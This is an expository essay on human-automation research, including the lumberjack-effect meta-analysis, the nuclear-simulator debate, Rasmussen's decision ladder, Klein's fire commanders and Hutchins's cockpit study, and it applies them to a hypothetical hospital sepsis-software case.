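If this is right, more automation should help while it works and hurt when it fails. Christopher Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested it in a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included air traffic control, flying drones and running industrial processes.

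Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by result, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Finally they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, which runs from −1 to 1:

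τ = (C − D) / √(A × P)

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one did better, and D is the number in which it did worse. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and P is the number that differ in performance. Suppose an experiment compares doctors working alone, doctors with software that diagnoses, and doctors with software that also proposes a drug. If the third group does significantly better than the other two, which are tied, then C = 2, D = 0, A = 3 and P = 2, so τ = 2/√6, or .816. τ would be the same whether the software saved one minute or thirty. For routine performance, τ is .816 in two of the experiments and −.816 in a third.

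Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the correlations with degree of automation were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 | 12 rose, 3 showed no relation, 1 fell |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −.337 | .031 | 5 fell, 3 showed virtually no relation, 1 rose |
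| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 | 6 fell, 4 showed no relation, 2 rose |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 | 5 fell, 4 showed no relation, 2 rose |

The benefit in routine work is clear, but the costs are less certain because their p-values come from one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, to about .06 for performance after a failure and .10 for situation awareness. However, of the nine experiments that measured performance both in routine work and after failures, eight had a higher correlation for routine work, and the ninth had a correlation of zero for both. That consistency is better evidence of a trade-off than either average alone.

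Coding results by significance also discards a lot of information. A small experiment that misses a real effect counts as a zero, and combining it with others doesn't recover the effect, though it might in an ordinary meta-analysis. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that they may have underestimated the trends for this reason. The averages give tiny and large experiments equal weight. None of the figures can be used to estimate how many wrong diagnoses a hospital's doctors would miss, since a correlation of −.337 between rankings has no units.

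The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined different measures of situation awareness. Some experiments froze the simulation and asked participants questions, and others used questionnaires. The meta-analysis also counted errors, such as following wrong advice without noticing, as signs of lost awareness, which has the circularity that critics of folk models complain about. The results also varied in ways the simple theory doesn't explain. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber studied intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. In the meta-analysis, both awareness and workload in their experiment rose with automation.

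### Between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to .68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −.90. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when automation starts selecting actions for them. They suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation.

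This result would be important for the sepsis ward because the hospital could let the software diagnose, keep much of the benefit, and have the doctor choose the drug to stay ready for when the software fails. It also counts against the common advice that a medium level of automation is best, since Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

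However, the boundary is a good hypothesis to test but a weak basis for a rule, because the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −.816 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them, Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, also worked on the meta-analysis. The two experiments may be sound, but −.90 is the average of two closely related results, which Onnasch and colleagues picked out after seeing the data.

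It is also unclear where the boundary would fall on the ward. According to Sokol and colleagues, doctors consider it best practice to give antibiotics quickly, even when they only suspect an infection. If a diagnosis of sepsis nearly always leads to antibiotics, software that makes the diagnosis also largely determines whether the patient gets them. The doctor still picks the drug and the dose, but may not reconsider whether the patient needs antibiotics.

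### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

The main challenge to the meta-analysis came from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had worked on simulator studies of nuclear power plants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and another gave serving military personnel an imagined future task that overlapped only partly with what they knew. That left one experiment with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. The correlation with routine performance was 1 for the pilots, −.816 for the first military group, and 0 for the other two groups.

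These results don't support a general rule, but they hardly contradict the trade-off either, because only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that there was almost no evidence on professionals. Onnasch and colleagues had reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but their data included too few experts to have much chance of detecting a difference.

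Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that levels help designers. A working group reporting to the US Federal Aviation Administration had found that several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, and the combinations don't form an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker went through two published scales and asked whether anyone was finding the concept useful, and nobody said yes. These are anecdotes, but they are relevant to whether designers and users can share the model's vocabulary.

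An attempt to measure levels of automation in realistic work was no more successful. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, tried to reproduce how two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by level of automation for a 1998 simulator experiment. They used the experiment's records to count how often and for how long automatic devices had acted, and how often operators had stepped in. Different formulas gave different answers, and almost any classification was possible. This is a problem for anyone who wants to say that one whole ward is more automated than another, but not for comparing two versions of the same tool, where the ranking is usually obvious.

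Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off using data from 2002. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a simulator that reproduced a whole nuclear control room, following operating procedures with the help of a computerised system. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedure.

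In every scenario, the crew tested the pressure relief system for about half an hour by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which the crew could deal with by closing the block valve on the same line. A disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, then made the relief system act again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the same fault returned. The valve that stuck and the cause of the disturbance varied between scenarios.

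The degree of automation had no significant effect on how fast or how well the crews dealt with the fault, or on their workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect implies. The researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators after each scenario to rate how important readings such as temperatures or pressures had been, then comparing their answers with experts' ratings.

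Jamieson and Skraaning described that rise as accounting for 30% of the variation, but this figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The general test for any difference among the four conditions gave F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = .05, or about 11% of the variation by the usual conversion, 3F/(3F + 63). Operators said that they had more difficulty as automation increased, with F(3, 63) = 5.12, or about 20% by the same conversion. Jamieson and Skraaning marked this result as support for the lumberjack model. When both are measured this way, the result that fits the model is larger than the one that contradicts it, though the first is operators' opinion and the second is at least a kind of test.

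An earlier experiment on automated procedures had partly contrary results. Automation made routine work more efficient (F(2, 10) = 6.80, p < .014) but did not change performance after a fault, awareness or workload. The slides describe the participants as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another, so the experiment isn't strong evidence about professionals.

### What counts as a failure

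Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most basic was that the automation had not failed. A valve stuck, but the procedure system that helped the crew kept working, and a better tool for managing faults might well help people manage them. To test the lumberjack effect, the procedure system would have had to break down, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical problem.

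Suppose a blood analyser on the ward breaks and the software waits for a result that never comes. The doctor can see that something is stuck and can still use the software for everything else. If the software instead misdiagnoses a urinary infection as pneumonia and proposes the wrong drug, the doctor has no visible sign that the advice is wrong. The nuclear experiment was more like the broken analyser. The stuck valve did affect the automation, because the procedure system could not go on to its next step, but the crews never had to find a mistake in its advice.

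In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation cases to argue that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad to explain much. In a 2024 commentary, Endsley agreed with them on this point, against Wickens, and accepted the stuck valve as representative of many real failures. That seems right, since the people on shift have to cope with the problem whichever component caused it. But a result for one kind of failure doesn't apply to another, and the meta-analysis had mostly covered a different kind, complete breakdowns after which people worked by hand.

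Wickens and colleagues also objected to measuring situation awareness by ratings of importance, which may reflect general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of what is happening in it. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that operators gave the ratings at the end, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. The researchers replied in 2024 that nobody has a fully validated measure for this kind of work, that freezing a simulation intrudes on it, and that the meta-analysis had itself accepted very indirect measures. These points are fair but don't answer the objection, because the result shows that operators with more automation agreed more with the experts about what was important, not that they knew more about the state of the plant.

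One remaining objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to .94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The effects on response time and task performance were still not significant (p = .78 and p = .70). A large effect in that simulator is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could still exist and might matter in a nuclear plant.

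### Endsley's criticisms and the 2024 rejoinder

Endsley's commentary added other criticisms. After the first stuck valve, the crews would hardly have been surprised by the next. They had no competing tasks and were working through a checklist, which Endsley thought less likely to put people out of the loop. The displays may have shown what the automation was doing so clearly that nobody lost track of it. The lumberjack effect also concerns probabilities, so a few experiments without it don't refute it. Endsley also noted that some of the supposedly contrary experiments had results in the expected direction. In one, with three participants in each condition, performance was worse at high automation (p = .07). In another, with six participants, responses were slower when the automation was unreliable (p = .16).

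In their rejoinder, Jamieson and Skraaning answered the complaint about competing tasks by saying that operators had been handling several problems at once. The solution was also far from obvious, because some crews found it, some tried less useful approaches and some never solved the scenario. They also corrected Endsley's argument that the overlapping error bars cast doubt on the differences in awareness. Overlapping bars don't cast doubt on a difference when the same people take part in every condition.

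They did not fully answer the point about surprise. They said the first half hour was meant to let the crew observe the failure. Randomly assigning scenarios to conditions prevents one condition from always coming last, but a fourth stuck valve still wouldn't surprise the crew. The experiment is therefore informative about recurring faults that crews already know about. A doctor who sees the software make its first wrong diagnosis in three months is in a different position, because the doctor doesn't expect the error.

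The argument about probabilities only partly defends the lumberjack effect. As Endsley said, a tendency can hold despite a few exceptions. But Endsley also held that higher awareness under high automation would be "somewhat consistent" with the model when people have no second task. If awareness can rise or fall, the model has to specify in advance when each will happen, or almost any result will fit it. Jamieson and Skraaning similarly argued that the model's defenders can either show the effect in realistic settings or change the model.

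Endsley also drew evidence from a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, classing 58% as cases in which pilots were out of the loop or had lost awareness. These cases show that professional pilots have these problems too, but they can't show that more automation makes the problems more frequent, because the list leaves out flights without an accident or incident.

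Both sides would benefit from experiments with better-designed automation failures. The psychologist Shayne Loft, commenting on the dispute, admitted that most experiments, including Loft's own, give participants a fixed number of random failures. At work, people learn when a machine is likely to be wrong. A nurse may discover, for example, that the sepsis software gives more false alarms after surgery, when a fast pulse is common anyway. Participants can't learn such patterns if the failures are random.

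### Showing what the automation is doing

Designers can act on Endsley's suggestion about displays. Automation transparency means letting people see directly what the automation is doing, what it is for and what it can do. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reported three experiments on transparency with licensed crews in full-scope simulators.

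The first two experiments concerned automation of individual parts of the plant, including controllers, which hold a quantity such as pressure steady, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. Making these devices visible appeared to improve human performance. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays to show what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear again.

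This makes good displays a less likely explanation for the missing trade-off in the study of stuck valves, which also concerned automated procedures, but doesn't rule them out. For the sepsis software, a display showing "waiting for the blood test" is like the first kind of transparency, while a page of reasons for a diagnosis is closer to the second. A hospital shouldn't assume that the page of reasons will help just because the simpler display does.

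### Six railway signallers

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson provide some independent evidence on experts. They tested six railway signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, on the railway's training simulator. The signallers worked for half an hour under each of three arrangements. In one they set every route by hand, in another they had the system repeat fixed routes, and in the third they used a system that set routes from the timetable and settled conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

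Performance, scored against the timetable, averaged 75.2% by hand, 81.8% with fixed routes and 84.8% with the most automation. Both automated arrangements were significantly better than manual work, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Workload also fell as automation increased. Before the platform closed, signallers rated it 4.40 on a nine-point scale when working by hand and 1.77 with the most automation. After the closure, the rating with the most automation rose to 3.69, the steepest rise of the three, but it was still lower than the rating for manual work before the closure.

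These results support the first half of the lumberjack effect among experts but provide little evidence about the second. Signallers had to take over some of the timetable system's work because it copes badly with disruption, but a researcher announced the closure, so they did not have to detect the problem themselves. Each half-hour also had a single performance score, which combined the normal and disrupted periods. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because no validated method existed for signalling, but they did record how people sat. With the most automation, signallers spent about six minutes in every fifteen leaning back and watching the screens, compared with about twenty seconds when working by hand. This could mean that they were drifting out of the loop, or just that they were sensibly watching a system that was working.

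### How much a hospital can rely on

Onnasch and colleagues showed that more automation usually improves routine performance in the laboratory. They also found reasonable evidence that it makes sudden breakdowns harder to handle, at least for students on tasks they have recently learned. The boundary they draw between analysis and action needs independent tests. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that these findings should not be treated as reliable predictions for professionals in complex work. Whether professionals escape the trade-off is still an open question, as Wickens and colleagues said, because Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment did not measure routine performance, used a doubtful measure of awareness and never had the automation give wrong advice.

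For the sepsis software, the four stages are still useful as a list of points where the hospital could stop automating, and the ten levels as a reminder to ask what happens if the doctor does nothing. Before relying on the doctor as a safeguard, the hospital would have to run a trial with its own staff. It could compare the version that only diagnoses with the version that also proposes a drug, and include some nights when the software goes down and some when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. For an AI system that gives reasons, such wrong answers matter more than outages, and the meta-analysis hardly separates the two.

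The trial should also record what doctors do with each version. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that software meant to support a decision often unintentionally automates it, leaving the person as a passive supervisor. They offer this as an argument, not an experimental result, but it exposes a weakness in any scale that classifies only the machine. Software that suggests one drug is classified as level 4. If the doctor copies every suggestion into the order without reading the notes, the patient gets the same treatment as at level 7, although the hospital's records will still show that a doctor made the decision.

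## Field studies of skilled people at work

A trial of two versions of the sepsis software can show which version leads doctors to miss fewer wrong diagnoses, but not what an experienced nurse notices on walking into a room. A designer could therefore remove something useful without knowing it was there. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to fill this gap by recording and interviewing skilled people. They studied different jobs in different ways and produced different models.

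### Technicians who talked while they worked

Jens Rasmussen, of the Danish nuclear research establishment at Risø, wanted a model of the people who run industrial plants. The plants had become so large that designers had to plan for very rare faults, and they could not use trial and error to improve a control room for a fault that had never happened. In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976), he argued that combining results from isolated psychological experiments would not produce such a model. The usual problem was whether operators would think about a rare fault in the right way under real working conditions, not whether they were able to deal with it.

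Rasmussen and a colleague analysed 40 spoken records of electronics technicians looking for faults. When measurements were unpleasant or risky, the technicians reasoned carefully from how the equipment was built and how it worked. In normal workshop conditions, they followed the usual path of the signal from one measuring point to the next and judged each reading by itself. This took little effort, and they did it even when the information they already had could have led them to the fault faster.

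Records from power stations during start-up revealed less. Operators mentioned what state the plant was in and what they would do next, but rarely how they knew. They seldom quoted a reading or planned aloud. Rasmussen accepted that people may find it hard to talk for long periods, but thought it more likely that the operators were using routines they could not put into words. If so, asking people to think aloud works best for studying the thinking they do when their routines fail. A researcher who asked a nurse to think aloud would learn a lot about how the nurse assesses puzzling patients, but very little about how the nurse can see at a glance that a patient is getting worse.

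### Skills, rules and knowledge

In 1983, Rasmussen divided skilled behaviour into three kinds:

- Skill-based behaviour is practised routine that runs without conscious attention, such as a nurse's hand movements in setting up a drip.
- Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule or procedure to a situation the person recognises, such as calling the doctor when a patient's blood pressure falls below a set limit.
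- Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how something works. People need it when no rule fits, for example when a patient's blood pressure keeps falling despite the usual treatment.

The division applies to what a person is doing at the time, not to the task. Setting up a drip is a skill for the nurse, but a student may have to follow written steps. The same reading can serve all three kinds of behaviour. A nurse may watch the blood pressure continuously while adjusting a drip, use it as a cue to apply a rule, or try to explain it. A designer therefore can't tell from the display alone which kind of behaviour it will support.

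### A patient on the decision ladder

Rasmussen also arranged the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it into a diagram that later writers call the decision ladder. One side goes up from noticing to understanding, and the other goes down from choosing a goal to acting. A novice would have to follow the full sequence, but experts take shortcuts across the ladder. They may perceive a situation directly as a job to be done, or jump from one conclusion to another because experience has linked the two. The four-stage model of automation doesn't include these shortcuts.

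Suppose that a patient in bed 7, two days after bowel surgery, has a fast pulse and has become confused. The steps might look like this:

| Step | What a newcomer has to do | What an experienced nurse may do | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Realise that something is wrong | Sees it on entering the room | Flag the patient |
| 2. Observe | Measure pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure | Takes in colour, breathing and confusion together | Collect the readings in the record |
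| 3. Identify | Work out that it may be sepsis | Skips this | Offer a diagnosis |
| 4. Interpret | Work out what could happen by morning | Skips this | Estimate the risk |
| 5. Weigh goals | Compare the danger of delay with that of needless antibiotics | Skips this | Show both risks |
| 6. Define the task | Decide that a doctor must come now | Comes straight here from step 2 | Recommend an urgent visit |
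| 7. Plan | Find out whom to call and which samples to take | Knows this by heart | Show who is on call, with a checklist |
| 8. Act | Call the doctor and take blood | Does the same | Page the doctor |

An aid for steps 3 to 5 saves no work for the experienced nurse, who already skips them, though it might help a newcomer. Software could help everybody by collecting readings that are already in the record and looking up who is on call. But if it required a suspected source of infection before paging the doctor, the nurse would have to go back to step 3, and the patient would wait longer.

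Somebody has to do steps 3 to 5 before choosing a drug, and the nurse's shortcut leaves them to the doctor. If the software does them instead, the doctor starts near step 7 and has to go back up the ladder to check the result. The ladder shows where this problem arises, but not how often doctors will do this check.

Shortcuts can also go wrong. The patient in bed 7 may be bleeding internally, which can also cause a fast pulse and confusion. Calling the doctor immediately is right in either case, but starting antibiotics could leave the bleeding untreated. Rasmussen found that people reason through the steps in detail only when they recognise that something is uncertain or ambiguous. The software might therefore help most by highlighting a result that doesn't fit what the nurse suspects, such as a falling red-cell count, rather than repeating the suspicion.

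Hollnagel classes the decision ladder as a theory generalised from observation. As a theory it rules out very little, because experts can start at any step, skip large parts and even move backwards (Naikar, 2010, *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*). Naikar defends the ladder as a template for recording what has to be done, regardless of who does it or how. This defence is fair, but such a template can't predict how many of the software's errors a doctor will catch.

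### Cummings's allocation rule

Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour aren't enough for an engineer to decide what to automate. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, added expertise and uncertainty to make a rule for dividing work between people and computers. Expertise is a fourth kind of behaviour, which people acquire by using their knowledge in widely varied conditions. For example, a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown for as long without any. A situation is uncertain when nobody can determine it precisely, perhaps because a sensor is unreliable or information is missing. People's advantage over computers grows with uncertainty and with each step from skills to expertise.

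| Behaviour | Cummings's advice | A ward example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable | A pump keeps a drip at a set rate |
| Rule | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested | Software flags readings outside set limits |
| Knowledge | The machine organises, filters and combines data | Software gathers the results that bear on an unexplained fever |
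| Expertise | Human reasoning is superior, with the machine as an aid | A doctor treats a patient whose signs fit no usual pattern |

Cummings illustrates knowledge-based behaviour with the airliner that lost its engines and landed in the Hudson River in 2009. The captain had to decide whether to try to reach a nearby airport or land on the water, while the flight computer trimmed the aircraft and worked out the best gliding speed, which pilots find difficult to maintain. Rule-based work can also need people when there is enough uncertainty. For example, route-planning software usually finds the fastest route, but it may not have information about an accident.

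Cummings left knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise to people on the grounds that they, "for now, are outside the realm of computers". That is no longer true, so the last two rows of the table are out of date, as is the human column of the Fitts list. On the ward, the order in which tasks suit automation is almost reversed. Software can suggest causes for an unexplained fever but can't insert a drip, which an experienced nurse does almost without thinking. Cummings gave part of the reason: even the most advanced surgical robots were still under a surgeon's direct control because their sensors were not good enough. If so, what a machine can sense and physically do matters more than the kind of thinking involved.

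The part of the rule about uncertainty is easier to defend, because software that reasons well can still lack information. But uncertainty is a reason to involve a person only if that person has information the software lacks. For example, a doctor who is phoned at four in the morning about the patient in bed 7 may have less information than the software.

*Informing Autonomous System Design Through the Lens of Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Behaviors* (Cummings, 2018) presents the framework as a way to help people from different technical backgrounds think about how to divide tasks between people and automation. It still works for that purpose if designers treat it as a set of questions about sensors and missing information rather than as a ranking of what people do best.

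### Fire commanders who saw only one option

Cummings counted quick, intuitive judgment as a mark of expertise. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied such judgment in firefighters. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first fire chief Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions", and said he just followed protocol.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. Each officer described at least one difficult or unusual incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then reconstructed the order of events and asked about every point where the officer could have done something else. The 32 incidents contained 156 of these decision points, and the officers estimated that they had made 132 of the decisions in under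 a minute.

At 127 of the 156 points, or 81%, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Officers compared options at fewer than 12%. The results were very different for one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had dealt with:

| How the officer decided | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
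| Recognised the situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Recognition accounted for 45% of the decisions at the pumping station, compared with 87% elsewhere. This suggests that recognition depends on having met similar cases before. However, the crews at the pumping station also made many decisions as a group, and groups may discuss options that one person would never put into words.

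Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the model, an experienced commander recognises a situation as typical, and so knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and what people usually do. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action, and goes ahead if it seems likely to work. Otherwise, the commander changes the action or considers the next option, without having to compare options side by side.

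In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign above a highway. The commander thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front, and rejected it because turning her over would be dangerous. He then rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, and finally chose a firefighter's ladder belt, which fastens from behind. He decided in less than a minute. But the belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only later that a simple rope would have been better. The model describes only how he chose, and Klein and colleagues did not set out to study whether the decisions were correct.

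The figure of 81% also depends on how the researchers counted decision points. They included any point where at least two options existed, even if the officer had thought of only one. When officers couldn't name another option, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might do, or suggested something themselves. Officers had more than one option in mind at only 28 of the 156 points. They compared options at 16 or 18 points (the report gives both figures), so when a second option did come to mind, they seem to have compared the two more often than not. The study supports the claim that experienced commanders seldom think of a second option, but not the claim that they avoid comparing options when they have them.

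Another problem is that an officer might forget an option he considered for two seconds a year ago. To avoid leading the officers, Klein and colleagues first asked for rules, calculations and comparisons, and looked for another explanation only when they got none. They also chose difficult incidents, where comparisons should have been more common. These precautions make it less likely that the interviewers suggested the idea of recognition to the officers, but they don't recover forgotten options. The team also didn't formally test whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way, though colleagues reviewed each analysis.

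The model is still useful to designers. If experts choose by recognising the situation, a display of how a patient's signs changed overnight should help a doctor more than a list of twelve antibiotics. Naikar considers the model and the ladder complementary, because the model describes one strategy that experts use in familiar situations, while the ladder also covers novices and unfamiliar situations. It is unclear how far the model applies to sepsis. A fire commander soon sees whether the water is working, but a night doctor may go home before the laboratory confirms an infection and so has fewer chances to learn which patterns to trust.

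### A cockpit that remembers speeds

Rasmussen and Klein studied how individuals think, while Hutchins studied a whole cockpit in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). His approach, called distributed cognition, treats thinking as something that can be spread across several people and their tools.

An airliner slowing to land has to extend its slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that provide enough lift at low speed. If the crew extends them too late, the aircraft may stall, and if too early, the air puts a heavy load on the slats and flaps. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. An MD-80 weighing 122,000 pounds must stay above 227 knots with both retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. It lands at 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees.

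About half an hour before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from a display and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. This pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of an airspeed dial to those speeds. Later, as the needle approaches a marker, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap handle.

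With the markers in place, the pilots only have to see whether the needle is close to one, rather than remember the numbers and compare them with the dial. Hutchins objected to calling the speed bugs a memory aid for pilots. In his view, the cockpit as a whole now did the remembering, and the pilots' own memories had not improved. A Fitts-style list has no place for this function, because neither the pilots nor a machine performs it alone.

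The speeds appear in several places, so the crew has many chances to catch mistakes. If one pilot sets a marker wrongly, the two dials will disagree. But if a pilot picks the wrong card, the dials will agree on the wrong speeds, and the crew will catch the mistake only if somebody compares the weight on the card with the weight display just above it. The same thing could happen on the ward. If somebody mistypes a patient's weight, the software's dose, the doctor's order and the pharmacy's label may all match but be wrong. To catch the error, somebody has to check the weight against the patient.

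Pilots also use the equipment in ways nobody designed. Another orange marker, about ten knots wide at its base, shows the target speed. If the needle touches any part of the marker, the pilot knows the aircraft is within five knots of the target. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar instrument told Hutchins that the specifications didn't include the width of the base. A designer who worked only from them could make the marker narrower and remove this undocumented function.

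Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and also drew on simulator recordings and airline manuals. But the paper gives what he calls a "somewhat stylized account" of the procedure, without extended examples from actual flights. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, and he compared the cockpit only with an imagined one without speed bugs. The study makes a good case that the memory is spread across people and instruments, but it doesn't show how many errors this arrangement prevents.

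### People and machines as one system

In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed studying people and machines together, as Sanderson recounts in *Understanding Cognitive Work* (2017). In their 2005 book, they defined a cognitive system as one that can use experience to change its behaviour and so keep order as it pursues a goal. Either a person or a machine can meet this definition. A joint cognitive system combines one cognitive system with others, or with the objects and rules it uses, so the term covers both a nurse with a thermometer and a whole hospital ward.

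Hutchins traced information as it moved from a card to speech to a dial. Hollnagel and Woods focused more on whether the whole system keeps a process under control. Hollnagel's contextual and extended control models describe this kind of control in more detail. Woods also argued that researchers can't study the people, their tools and the demands of the work separately and then add up the results. Sanderson writes that the data must therefore come from qualified people doing realistic work with representative tools.

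This approach is useful for studying failures such as the sepsis flag that the nurse and the doctor each leave to the other, but less useful for deciding who should answer the flag. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that if people and machines count as a single unit, it is unclear how far the approach can be used to study how work is organised between them. A designer who has to allocate functions must at some point consider the people and the machines separately.

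Woods and Hollnagel also wanted to draw general laws from particular workplaces. They built on a procedure that Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen described in *Notes on Human Performance Analysis*, a 1981 report on nuclear reactor operators. Researchers using this procedure put recordings and interviews on one timeline, classify what each person did, look for patterns across cases and describe those patterns without mentioning the workplace. Sanderson gives the example of a study by Xiao, who saw anaesthetists fill syringes in advance and lay them out systematically. In more general terms, the syringes served as reminders and reduced later work. The most general conclusion was that experienced people simplify complex work by anticipating what will happen and rearranging their workspace.

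A researcher has to choose the categories at each stage, and another might choose different ones. The final statement is also so general that it seems to fit almost any workplace. Woods and Hollnagel replied that researchers must also work in the opposite direction, using the general claim to predict how people will perform with a particular new design and then testing the prediction. This is a good answer if somebody runs the test. For example, Kim Vicente built two displays for controlling the same heating process and based one of them on a theory about how operators handle unexpected disturbances, so that the results could count against the theory.

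### Studying work that does not exist yet

Field researchers can't observe how people work with software that nobody has built. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* divides this problem into two parts. First, observations depend on events, because they cover only what happened while the researcher was there. Hutchins recorded in detail how a navy crew worked out its ship's position, but that record didn't match how the crew worked on the day the gyrocompass failed and they had to reorganise. Second, observations depend on devices, because new software changes the habits that researchers recorded.

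In what Woods and colleagues call a "staged world", researchers set up a situation and have real practitioners deal with it. According to Sanderson, this keeps the work authentic while making the research more efficient. For example, a hospital could stage a night shift with real nurses, actors as patients and an early version of the software, and include a wrong diagnosis that might take months to turn up on a real ward. The researchers would still choose the events, so the nurses would face only the surprises the researchers had thought of.

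Cognitive work analysis tries to avoid depending on observed behaviour at all. It developed from studies in process plants, electronics workshops, libraries, hospitals and factories, according to Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*. Instead of describing how people work now, the analyst identifies the constraints on how anyone could do the work. There are five parts, which on the sepsis ward might cover:

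- the work domain: what the ward is for, which drugs, beds and tests it has, and what the law allows
- the activity: what has to be done in situations that recur, often set out on a decision ladder, without saying who does it
- the strategies: the different ways of doing it, including ones that people avoid because they take too long but a machine could use
- the social organisation: which people or machines could do each part
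- the competencies: what each of them would need to be able to do, using the division into skills, rules and knowledge.

In the fourth part, the analyst allocates the work, mostly by ruling out those who can't do it. Software can't give an injection, and neither can a doctor on the phone, so someone at the bedside has to do it. Several candidates may remain for choosing the drug, including the doctor, the software and perhaps a pharmacist. The analyst keeps all of them as options, and the design should support each one, so that the staff can divide the work according to what happens that night.

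*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites a study of military transport scheduling in which designers used elements of cognitive work analysis to specify how people and automation should collaborate. Roth and colleagues found in 2018 that the schedules a machine proposed were usually out of date, because circumstances such as the commander's priorities had changed. When people could adjust the settings behind the proposals and also create their own schedules, they considered a wider range of options than they might have alone, though the added options were not necessarily better. Analysts have also used cognitive work analysis to design teams for airborne command and for maritime surveillance aircraft. In experiments, people performed better with displays based on some of its concepts than with conventional displays.

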